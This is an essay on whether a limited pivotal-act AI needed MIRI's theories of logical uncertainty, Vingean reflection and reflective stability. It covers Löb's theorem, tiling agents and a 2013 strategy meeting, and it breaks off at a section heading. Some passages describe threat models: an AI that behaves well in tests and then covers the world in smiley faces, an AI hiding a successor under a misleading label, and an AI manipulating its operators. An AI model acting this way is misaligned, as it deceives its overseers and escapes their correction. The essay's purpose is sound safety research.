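# Whether a pivotal-act AI required solutions to logical uncertainty and reflective stability

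## The limited system, the theoretical problems and three meanings of "required"

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action, done with the help of a powerful AI, that changes the world enough to stop others from later causing a catastrophe with AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. From about 2013, MIRI's researchers worked on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. They asked how a reasoner should treat mathematical statements it has not proved, how far it can trust a successor more capable than itself, and what it should choose when others can predict its choice. This research is called "agent foundations" or "highly reliable agent design".

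MIRI also came to recommend that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the range of intellectual work that people can, be a limited system with one decisive task. Its 2017 plan used the phrase "minimal aligned AGI". The recommendation does not fit neatly with the mathematics, much of which concerns a reasoner that may rewrite itself and act far beyond human oversight. A machine that does one job under supervision and then stops might need very little of that theory, or it might need most of it if the hard part is getting a powerful machine to do any job reliably.

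### One decisive task

The case for a pivotal act starts from Yudkowsky's forecast, in a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that at best only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world once somebody turned up its intelligence. One of the first groups would have to use its AGI to prevent this, since Yudkowsky knew of nothing that people could do unaided. Yudkowsky wanted "the least dangerous, most easily aligned thing-to-do-with-an-AGI" that was still powerful enough to work. (An aligned AI is one that reliably pursues the goals its builders meant it to have.) The usual example was an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines and uses them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. Yudkowsky did not propose doing this, but used the example to convey how much power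 the act would take, and said that the act actually intended would be easier to align.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them by Yudkowsky.) The article compares AI research to dealing from a deck in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. By this standard, neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis is a pivotal act. An AGI that scanned fifty researchers' brains and ran the copies at 10,000 times normal speed would qualify, because the copies could then do decades or centuries of unhurried work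 on alignment.

Making an AI safe is easy if it need not do anything important. Arbital's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A more serious candidate is a sealed machine that can only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A checker verifies each proof and then discards it. Such a machine looks fairly safe, but nobody has an obvious way to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. Anyone who proposes a limited AI therefore has to name a pivotal act and show that an AI restricted to that act would be much safer to build than an unrestricted one.

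Arbital's *Minimality principle* advises builders to compare the dangers of two plans by the thinking each demands of the AI, and to give less weight to how risky the physical actions appear. A search for strategies across every field of knowledge is more dangerous than a search within one field, so a good design would make the wide searches rare, show them to the operators and wait for permission. Comparing plans this way has some surprising results. When Ngo suggested that the AI's task could be to make progress on alignment itself, Yudkowsky replied that this was worse than engineering nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

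Yudkowsky had in mind a task AGI, a general AI that carries out limited tasks set by its operators and has no lasting goal of its own across the world. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with a "Sovereign", an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. A task AGI can complete a task with a bounded amount of effort, and further effort does not keep making the result count as better. It can ask its operators what they meant, and they have to describe only one job, whereas the builders of a Sovereign would have to describe everything that people value. It also needs only enough power for the job, though Yudkowsky warned in *Limited AGI* that this limit is harder to impose than it looks, because gaining more power is a useful step toward almost any goal. In Arbital's estimate, building a task AGI instead of a Sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to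 "insanely difficult".

Some researchers reject the idea of a pivotal act. In the discussion under the essay *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one critic argued that safety in complex systems rarely comes from a single heroic step. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, and the critic expected most AI safety to come about the same way. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that general rules about complex systems cannot show whether AGI is an exception to them, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good outcome without some deliberate, major step. The critic's approach does not rely on a single decisive machine, so it provides no fixed list of what such a machine must be able to do.

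### Four theoretical problems

MIRI's research agenda, set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), was already written with a modest first system in mind. Soares and Fallenstein expected that people could hand over part of the work to early AI systems if those systems were trustworthy enough. They therefore argued that research should concentrate on what people had to understand to build "a minimal reliable generally intelligent system". The agenda included logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection and decision theory. Reflective stability, which is closely tied to Vingean reflection, came up wherever an agent could change itself.

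**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about statements that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares a coin toss with the 87,653rd digit of pi. Thinking cannot reveal how an unseen coin landed, but anyone who can compute pi can find out whether the digit is odd or even. Until then, even odds seem sensible. Ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer, because it requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If the digit is odd, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is odd, as any truth of arithmetic does, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The problem is older than AI safety. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed a version from the statistician Leonard Savage, who noted that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute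 it to obey the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Soares and Fallenstein considered the difficulty pervasive, since an agent that predicts the results of a plan or a piece of software is nearly always guessing at something it could in principle calculate. MIRI's main answer was logical induction, a 2016 theory of how to assign and revise such probabilities.

**Vingean reflection** is reasoning reliably about an agent more capable than oneself, whose particular thoughts one cannot predict. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found it impossible to write a story about a character of superhuman intelligence. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, or they could have played as well as it did, yet they had good reason to believe that it would try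 to win and would do it well. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that this kind of knowledge goes beyond a list of likely moves. At every turn, a player writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and then faces a second opponent that picks its moves at random from those same probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random one. A surprising move from Deep Blue would therefore worry the player, while one from the random opponent would be welcome.

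The same thing happens when an AI designs its own replacement. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says the AI must approve the design without knowing exactly what the new system will see, think or do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* extends the point to any agent deciding whether to think for another minute, because it cannot know its later thoughts in advance. An AI that demands a mathematical proof that its successor is trustworthy meets the Löbian obstacle, which prevents it from fully trusting a successor that uses the same proof system.

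A feature of an agent has **reflective stability** if the agent would choose to keep it when able to rewrite itself or build a successor. The feature may be a goal, a way of making decisions or a limit on what the agent does. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill and knows what he would do after taking it. His peacefulness is reflectively stable. A stable feature is not necessarily good, since an AI that wants only paperclips will build successors that want only paperclips. Some limits that sound safe are also unstable. Arbital's *Reflective stability* describes a "satisficer", an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough. It would be willing to build another satisficer, but it might also build a maximizer, which always seeks the best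 possible result, because the maximizer's results would also be good enough.

**Decision theory** is the study of which action is best, given what an agent knows and wants. MIRI's difficulty began with cases in which others can predict the agent. For example, a lender who is an excellent judge of character might lend only to people who will repay. Once a borrower has the money, keeping it looks like the better choice if there is no penalty, but a borrower who reasons this way never gets the loan. Soares and Fallenstein used the purer case of a program that plays against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. Neither program can influence the other, so standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal. But the two are certain to make the same move, so both would do better by cooperating.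 Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list copies and trustworthy predictions of the agent among the main open problems in decision theory.

### What "required" can mean

Bridge building shows why the meaning of "required" matters. The theory of stress describes how a load spreads through a structure as internal forces, and where those forces will exceed what the material can bear. A bridge does no calculations and would stand even if everyone forgot the theory. Its designers need the theory to know before the bridge opens that it will carry loads nobody has yet put on it. Even for them, the theory is not strictly necessary for success, since Roman engineers lacked it and some of their bridges still stand. It gives designers a reason to expect a bridge to hold without having to test it first.

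Research on earthquakes is different, because designers can do without it in a region without earthquakes. They may still sensibly pay for it if nobody has mapped the faults and a collapse would kill hundreds of people. Some bridges also have powered dampers, whose controllers sense the sway and push against it, so the bridge itself must contain some model of its motion.

Claims about AI divide in the same way:

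- A result is *needed in the system* if the AI must embody it, as the damper's controller embodies a model of motion. An AI might, for instance, have to assign probabilities to unproved statements in the way that a correct theory prescribes.
- A result is *needed by the designers* if the builders must understand it in order to know what they are building and why it should work, whether or not the machine contains anything resembling it.
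- Work on a result is *contingency research* if the result matters only when some uncertain condition holds, such as that the AI will redesign itself.

Much of MIRI's 2014 argument was about what designers needed to understand. Soares and Fallenstein compared their work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the full tree, so nobody needed to build the ideal player. But Soares and Fallenstein argued that without the idea of the tree, a programmer would find it very hard to say why any practical shortcut deserved confidence. MIRI chose its problems similarly, by asking what researchers would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example with vast computing power and a very simple goal. A problem that remains even then points to a gap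 in understanding, since more hardware would not remove it.

The agenda did not always distinguish these meanings. On logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein first say that the AI's own reasoning must be reliable, which is a demand on the system, and then infer that researchers need a better theory of such reasoning, which is a demand on the designers. The inference needs the further premise that people cannot get reliable reasoning, or cannot know that they have it, without the theory. On Vingean reflection, they argue that if an AI will become superintelligent by modifying itself, everything depends on how well it reasons about its modifications. That particular argument would not apply to a builder who could reliably prevent self-modification.

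So different evidence bears on each claim. If a machine makes good guesses about unproved mathematics without being given a theory of how to do so, that is evidence against the view that engineers must build the theory in. It is much weaker evidence that they understand the machine well enough to trust it with a pivotal act. Those doing contingency research need to find out whether the condition will hold, and when. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) took this approach to reflective stability in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, they asked whether an AI's alignment will have to be reflectively stable before people can safely hand over useful intellectual work to it.

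The question is which of MIRI's theoretical results a limited AI needed to perform a pivotal act safely. A result might be required in the machine itself, in its designers' understanding, or only in a contingency that might never arise. Yudkowsky did not regard the answer as obvious. In the discussion beneath Arbital's article on task AGI, he thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be far harder to build than a cautious task AGI. But he gave some probability to the view that nearly all the difficulty lies in matters such as reflective stability and getting an AI "to do anything you specify, at all". In that case, going from the task AGI to the Sovereign would add only about 1% to the work.

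## 2000–2014: An AI that rewrites itself, and the problem of trusting its successor

Reflective stability became a requirement because of how Yudkowsky first expected powerful AI to arrive. In a 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. People would write a fairly weak program that was good at programming, and it would improve its own code. Each version would be better at making improvements than the last, until the program surpassed human ability. In May 2000 Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a document on building such a system, and declared that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. MIRI began the same year, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

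In a 2002 message, Yudkowsky called ordinary learning "weak" self-improvement because it does not make the improving process itself more powerful. A strongly self-improving system also changes that process, so past cases of learning gave no safe basis for predicting how fast it would advance. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, counted strong self-improvement among the advantages that an AI would have over human minds.

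Under this plan, people would write only the first version, and the AI's goal would then pass through a long series of rewrites that no person had checked. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a goal system meant to make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly", and "Friendly AI" became the name for the whole project. An AI with good goals would want to keep them, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill, but it could still introduce a bug while rewriting itself, as programmers do even when they want correct code. If a bug damages the part of the program that represents the goal, the next version will judge its own rewrites by the damaged goal and have no reason to repair it.

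### Why small errors add up

Suppose each rewrite carries an independent 0.1% chance of damaging the goal. The probability that the goal is still intact after n rewrites is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 99% after 10 rewrites, about 37% after 1,000, and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000.

An AI that rewrote itself a billion times could keep the total risk of failure below 1% only if the risk at each rewrite were about one in a hundred billion or less. Testing is a poor way to establish this, because 95% confidence would require roughly 300 billion trials in a row without a failure, even if every test were a fair sample of real rewrites.

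In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a June 2013 post introducing a paper written with Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky explained an interest in proof as a way to avoid a new risk of catastrophe at each rewrite, though not as a guarantee of absolute safety. A theorem is as reliable as its axioms, and a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong, the AI runs that risk once, however many rewrites it makes. Proof also suits the early rewrites because they would take place inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world.

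The argument's weak point is its assumption that the failures are independent. Suppose the 0.1% reflects doubt about a single flaw in the AI's method of checking, which would spoil every rewrite if it exists. Then the chance that 1,000 rewrites all succeed is 99.9%. Or suppose that each rewrite makes the AI a better programmer and halves the risk of the next one. The total risk then never exceeds 0.2%. So a self-rewriting AI must avoid taking on a new, independent risk of similar size with each rewrite. Proof is one way to do that, and there may be others. Yudkowsky claimed only that "something like mathematical reasoning may be appropriate" for certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development.

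### How Löb's theorem blocks trust

An agent might have a goal G and a proof system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action leads to G. One action it could take is to build a successor. The easiest successor to approve ought to be one with exactly the same design, including the same goal and proof system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent that approves such successors, which do the same in turn, a "tiling" agent, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

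Before building the successor, the parent needs a proof that whatever the successor does will lead to G. By Vinge's Principle it cannot go through the successor's actions one at a time, so it has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action leads to G. The parent can confirm this by inspecting the design.
2. So if the successor takes action b, T proves that b leads to G.
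3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So b leads to G.

The problem is in step 3. The notation □φ means "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. Arithmetic can express □φ by encoding proofs as numbers. The parent needs to prove □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true", for statements φ of the form "b leads to G". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove □φ → φ only if T can already prove φ, even though anyone who relies on T presumably believes its theorems. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

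Löb's proof starts from a sentence L that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to construct L so that it is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ. The proof also relies on three facts about T. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it. T can prove the general rule □φ → □□φ. And it can prove that if □(A → B) and □A both hold, so does □B. The argument then runs as follows:

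1. T proves L → (□L → φ), from the way L was constructed.
2. T therefore proves □L → □(□L → φ).
3. It follows that T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
4. T also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □φ.
5. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Together with line 4, this gives □L → φ.
6. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
7. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L.
8. From □L and line 5, T proves φ.

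The parent can therefore trust a successor's proof about action b only if it could already have proved the same thing itself. It cannot approve the successor's proofs in general, which it would need to do for a cleverer successor to be worth having. Adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom for every φ would be worse, because T would become inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, T would prove that 0 = 1, and an agent using T could then prove that any action leads to its goal.

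A parent with a stronger proof system than its successor avoids the problem. Let T+1 be T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true. A parent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, and one that uses T+2 can approve a successor that uses T+1. But each generation has a weaker system than the last, so if the first agent uses T+10, this method stops working after ten successors. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because the levels are then numbered by ordinals, which extend counting past infinity, and any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

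The successors also lose mathematical ability. For example, a Goodstein sequence can start from any whole number, and it usually grows enormous but always reaches zero eventually. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for each particular starting number but can't prove the general statement that it holds for all of them. Adding an axiom that Peano arithmetic's theorems are true makes the general statement provable. An AI that followed this route would therefore lose some of its mathematics each time it rewrote itself.

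### Partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for an agent to approve a successor without this steady loss. One uses an infinite chain of systems T0, T1, T2, ..., each of which accepts the proofs of the next. A simple version fails because T0 can renumber its own proofs to show that T1 proves everything T0 does. Since T0 accepts T1's proofs, it then accepts its own, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

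The repair is to have Tn accept the proofs of the next system only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard set theory underlying mathematics. T0 can check this condition for any particular n but cannot prove it for every n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent, so the renumbering no longer works. But T0 can also prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition always held. It therefore proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which hardly any mathematician believes.

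The chain has another defect, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, but it doesn't matter when. If today's version can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure it gets pressed, it can leave the button alone. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

The other remedy, "parametric polymorphism", uses a single system for every generation. The system includes a symbol k for some whole number, but has no information about which one. Its new axiom is that if k is greater than zero and the system proves a statement, then the statement is true once k − 1 replaces k. When a successor proves an action safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Viewed from outside the system, k can be arbitrarily large, so the chain of approvals can be arbitrarily long. But it is unclear what k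 would represent to the agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe in it.

So the Löbian obstacle does not rule out self-modification for an agent that relies on proof. But neither remedy produced beliefs that anyone would want to install in a machine, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that either had.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the extension to probability as the deeper problem. In logic, an agent can use an untrusted component to suggest proofs and a small trusted one to check them. A valid proof stays valid whatever the suggester hides, so the suggester can at worst withhold good proofs and leave the agent idle. With probabilities, the suggester can do harm by hiding information. Suppose the checker approves any bet worth at least $20 on average, and the suggester offers one that pays $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The checker approves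 the bet because it is worth $30 on average, but if the suggester had already observed that the coin landed tails, the bet is worth only $10. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could avoid this only by making the agent observe every uncertain quantity before it acted, which removes most of the reason for using probabilities.

They also lacked a good rule for an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent cannot search every option for the best one, and if it accepts any option that is good enough, it can fail in the same ways as a satisficer. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a design for a program that rewrites itself once it can prove that the change is an improvement, suggests another rule. The agent keeps its current plan until it finds a better one. But imagine an AI built to save humanity from an asteroid, whose starting plan is to do nothing. If the first alternative it finds is to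 save 1,000 people and then shut down, it will adopt that plan because it is better than doing nothing, and it will never consider how to deflect the asteroid.

Related work tried to give a reasoner probabilities about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano was developing this "probabilistic metamathematics", which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* traces to a MIRI workshop in November 2012. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent system cannot define truth for its own statements, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Christiano replaced truth with probability and allowed a small margin of error. If the probability of a statement lies strictly between two values a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that it lies between them. The system can therefore estimate its own probabilities to any degree of precision, but never exactly. For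 example, the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than one half" has a probability of exactly one half, but the system cannot determine whether the true figure is slightly lower. Christiano and others proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists. Their proof did not provide a way to compute it, and nobody yet knew how an agent could use it to decide whether to build a successor.

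In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that some proof-based agents can tile if they can prove that their environment has certain convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) simplified the conditions and showed that a causal graph, a network in which each variable depends on certain others, can be such an environment. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents that do not demand proof may not face the obstacle, but he did not show that agents reasoning with probabilities would tile. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* likewise treats self-trust as plausible for a reasoner that uses revisable heuristic arguments instead of proofs.

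Readers questioned from the beginning whether any of this was relevant to real AI. In the comments on Yudkowsky's June 2013 post, a critic suggested that one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. The critic argued that MIRI could justify the research only by showing that its model was more than one of perhaps ten billion equally likely ones. Yudkowsky answered that any formal starting point would be progress, because researchers could then say exactly what it failed to do. A paper on how one economy could build another while preserving a fixed set of basic prices would have interested him for the same reason.

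Yudkowsky conceded in the same discussion that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on the Löb problem brought anyone closer to Friendly AI, and that people able to build one might resolve the problem as a side effect of something else. But he also held that anyone who could not answer even the paper's simplified questions must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. This claim is about what the designers of a self-modifying AI need to understand.

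### The October 2013 meeting

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, discussed the research programme with three sympathetic outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI published a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved.

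Early on, Steinhardt disputed that AI researchers widely accepted reflection as an important problem, and doubted that a system which blindly reused whatever policy had worked before would function, let alone become dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are also just "what worked the last million times". Steinhardt considered brains a counterexample because they are robust. No single part makes the decisions, and the rest keeps working if a part is lost. Yudkowsky answered that people hardly modify themselves, and put humans at about 2 on a scale from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine. The two were partly talking about different things, because a mind that is robust to damage may pursue a new goal just as robustly if its goal changes.

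They also disagreed about whether builders had to design for safety from the start. Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees about its behaviour. Steinhardt saw a sliding scale, on which more technical research on safety would let builders add it later. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI would already be unsafe if it included a vision system that Google might build with statistical methods nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include such a system, provided the learning algorithm was well understood and the module only formed beliefs and made no decisions. A component that only suggested proofs could come from almost anywhere, as long as it was not a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky wanted much more rigour in the parts that chose actions, and most of all in the parts that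 chose changes to the AI itself. But the overall architecture had to come first, because Yudkowsky did not think anyone could add a Friendly design to a large existing AI system.

Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee "to do what the guarantee actually says", though Steinhardt suspected him of distrusting statistics altogether. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel whose contents do not change, it is reasonable to expect the next draw to succeed. But he worried that an AI tested while it was weak would later act as a superintelligence, in circumstances unlike the tests. His example was an AI that seems to make people happy because, at first, that is the only way it can make them smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers the world in smiley faces.

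Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because an AI that could make people smile would need to understand them in detail, and one with such a brittle picture of the world would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in the example understood the difference, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had seen only its past behaviour and did not know its goal. The rest of the system can detect a mistaken belief when its predictions fail, but nothing in the world similarly corrects a mistaken goal.

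Yudkowsky wanted the AI to reason about the outside world with probabilities, because first-order logic, the standard formal language of proofs, fits the world badly. The AI would prove theorems only about its own reasoning. Its method of modifying itself would then rest on "something that always works", much as a proof does. Yudkowsky estimated that 10% of the work would go into the rule by which the AI determined its values, and 90% into the rest of the AI, so that this rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

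Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought they would have much better tools once AI had advanced. He wanted researchers to work on the problems by experimenting on an actual AI. Yudkowsky replied in the published summary that AI might develop too fast for this, and that it was unclear whether an AI could be both extremely helpful with such problems and safe. Amodei suggested regularly clearing the AI's memory and limiting how often people acted on its advice, to give it less opportunity to manipulate them. Yudkowsky doubted this would help, because whatever made the AI manipulative the first time would do so again after the reset.

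Yudkowsky allowed for an intermediate stage, in which builders who were unsure of their full design would weaken it and keep people involved. He thought they should use any power the AI gave them to get out of that stage, not to immediately start optimizing the galaxy. This idea is close to the later pivotal act. But he thought builders had to understand the full problem before they could safely approximate a solution, just as nobody could build a good theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work with unlimited computing power.

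The participants then discussed another kind of limited system, an "oracle" that answers questions and has no goals. Steinhardt and Amodei thought it was fairly plausible. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible but would take about 50 years longer than a Friendly AI. This surprised Amodei, who had assumed Yudkowsky thought it was impossible or unsafe. Yudkowsky explained that powerful AI would probably help people design it, and asked, "If the AI doesn't have goals, how does it have design goals?" Without that help, human programmers would have to understand intelligence well enough to build a complete mind by themselves.

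Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that programmers already had help from compilers and proof assistants, which have no goals. Better tools like these might make up for much of the missing assistance, and people could test each one as thoroughly as they liked. According to the published summary, Steinhardt did not expect AIs below human level to have a huge effect on the development of later ones, while Yudkowsky expected a very powerful AI to optimize itself in a goal-directed way. If the AI's help was unnecessary, or if it could come from tools without goals, there was little reason to add 50 years.

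### If the first system does not redesign itself

Much of the requirement disappears if people design the first powerful system and it never rewrites itself. The argument that small risks compound depends on many rewrites. With a 0.1% chance of damage at each of a dozen rewrites, the chance of no damage is still almost 99%. The Löbian obstacle also loses its importance, because it concerns an agent that requires a proof before approving a successor, whereas people who inspect a machine and decide whether to run it do not have to trust a copy of themselves.

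In January 2014, Muehlhauser described how this might look in a further conversation with Steinhardt that MIRI (2014) published. An AI could use whatever methods worked for vision and movement, while engineers formally verified a fairly small core that made its decisions. His model was seL4, the verified central component of an operating system, which can run alongside unverified software. In a couple of decades, engineers might be able to verify a core a few orders of magnitude larger.

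Steinhardt was not convinced that anyone had to prove AI systems safe. Engineers already had reasonable methods for proving that a program met a formal requirement, but they were much worse at writing a requirement that matched what people wanted. Steinhardt thought researchers should work on that problem. Steinhardt also favoured methods that combined proof with probability, but was not sure that these methods required a solution to logical uncertainty. Decision theory seemed to Steinhardt unlikely to be relevant.

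Another option is to allow only some self-modification. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) studies reasoning systems with a notion of what they may legitimately assert, which is weaker than truth. Such a system can accept another agent's judgement that a particular action is permissible. It has more difficulty endorsing in advance every judgement a successor might make, as a self-rewriting machine must. Weaver suggested letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting the parts of its code that it may rewrite.

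A restriction like this may not be enough. One participant in the June 2013 discussion proposed an AI that could change its beliefs but not its procedures for thinking and deciding, then noted that the AI's goal makes sense only in terms of its beliefs, so a change in beliefs could change what the goal amounts to in practice. Another commenter argued that any agent that takes in information is "implicitly self-modifying all the time". If so, even an AI with fixed code needs some good way to judge how its future thinking will go. But it does not need to approve that judgement by a formal proof, and the Löbian obstacle arises from the proof.

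An AI that cannot change its own code might still build another AI. At the October meeting, Yudkowsky gave the example of researchers who ask an AI for software to run a protein laboratory that will cure malaria. The AI puts a small new AI in the software, because that is an effective way to do the job, under a label such as "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". It has created a successor without rewriting itself. Amodei expected people to catch this by asking the AI to predict what would happen with and without the extra component. Yudkowsky agreed that Friendly AI might be much easier than expected if people could read an AI's internal workings easily enough, and Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. To deal with the danger of hidden successors, a builder would need good tools for inspecting AI or a way to make the AI respect the purpose of its limits. The second is part of corrigibility,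 an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

The smiley-face example does not depend on self-modification either. A fixed AI can behave well in every test and then do something terrible when it gains new powers or meets new circumstances. A pivotal act would almost certainly put it in new circumstances, since nobody can rehearse the act at full scale. Here the designers of a limited system do need to understand its goal, but tiling theory offers them little help, because it is about preserving a goal and assumes that the first version has the right one.

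Yudkowsky's 50-year estimate concerned a system with no goals. A task AGI has limited goals, so it could help with its own design in the way Yudkowsky expected. Karnofsky favoured a planner that only recommends actions, as Google Maps recommends routes. Yudkowsky said that this planner, too, was goal-directed enough for its operators to ask it to design parts of itself. How much tiling theory the operators would then need depends on how they used the designs. They would need much less if they understood and tested each of a few dozen changes before accepting it than if the AI made a billion changes alone.

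## 2014–2016: Logical uncertainty and what logical induction solved

An AI that never modifies itself must still guess the results of calculations it has not done. An AI designing a nanomachine might know the laws of physics and the position of every atom in the design but not whether the nanomachine will work, because a full simulation would take too long. This logical uncertainty would remain even if builders tried to avoid the Löbian obstacle by forbidding self-modification or by not demanding proofs.

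### Why ordinary probability theory fails

The rule about implications that makes a perfect reasoner as sure of a digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2 applies to every theorem, however long its shortest proof. A reasoner that obeys the rule must give every theorem a probability of 1 and every disprovable statement a probability of 0 as soon as it accepts the axioms. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

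Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can never move a probability away from 0 or 1, so a reasoner already certain of a theorem learns nothing when somebody proves it.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the gap with a closed box containing an elaborate Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Probability theory can describe the uncertainty of a person who does not know which machine is in the box, but not that of a person who has the complete blueprint and cannot work out where the ball will emerge.

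Hacking and Christiano, among others, proposed applying the rule about implications only after someone has proved the implication. This lets a reasoner be unsure of a theorem. But as Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out, it does not determine what probability the reasoner should assign before there is a proof, which is when the reasoner needs a probability.

### The 2014 case for a better theory

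Soares and Fallenstein wanted better grounds for trusting an AI than good test results. They cited a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a program that imitates evolution had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Its circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed the test, but it would presumably have failed in a room without the computers.

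They argued that to trust a system outside its tests, people must know precisely what problem it is supposed to solve and why this system will solve it. Nobody could explain why a practical system would work before somebody had designed one. Researchers could already try to state the problem, but they had no adequate statement of it for reasoning under logical uncertainty. They could check afterwards how many of an AI's guesses were correct, but they had no general account of what made a guess reasonable at the time.

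The agenda's section "Why These Problems?" set four conditions for choosing research topics. Researchers had to be able to make progress immediately, without knowing what advanced AI would look like. The topic had to be neglected by others, which is why Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification even though they considered it crucial. It also had to help build aligned systems in particular and be work that people could not safely hand over to an AI.

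Logical uncertainty does not fit the condition about alignment well, because every capable AI has to guess the results of calculations, aligned or not. But Soares and Fallenstein warned that engineers might build generally intelligent machines before anyone understood reliable reasoning well enough to align them. In that case, ordinary progress in AI would not supply the theory in time.

The condition about delegating work matters most for a limited system, since people might use such a system to do the missing research. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people could ask a very intelligent AI for faster approximations to Bayesian reasoning, because they already understand the ideal being approximated. People without probability theory would find it far harder to delegate the task of "finding good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", because they could not be sure they had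 asked the right question. This argument is about what the operators must understand, and it is strongest when the AI's task is to improve reasoning itself. Operators who want a nanomachine do not have to define good reasoning in their request, though they do need the AI to make good predictions about the nanomachine.

### Probabilities as prices

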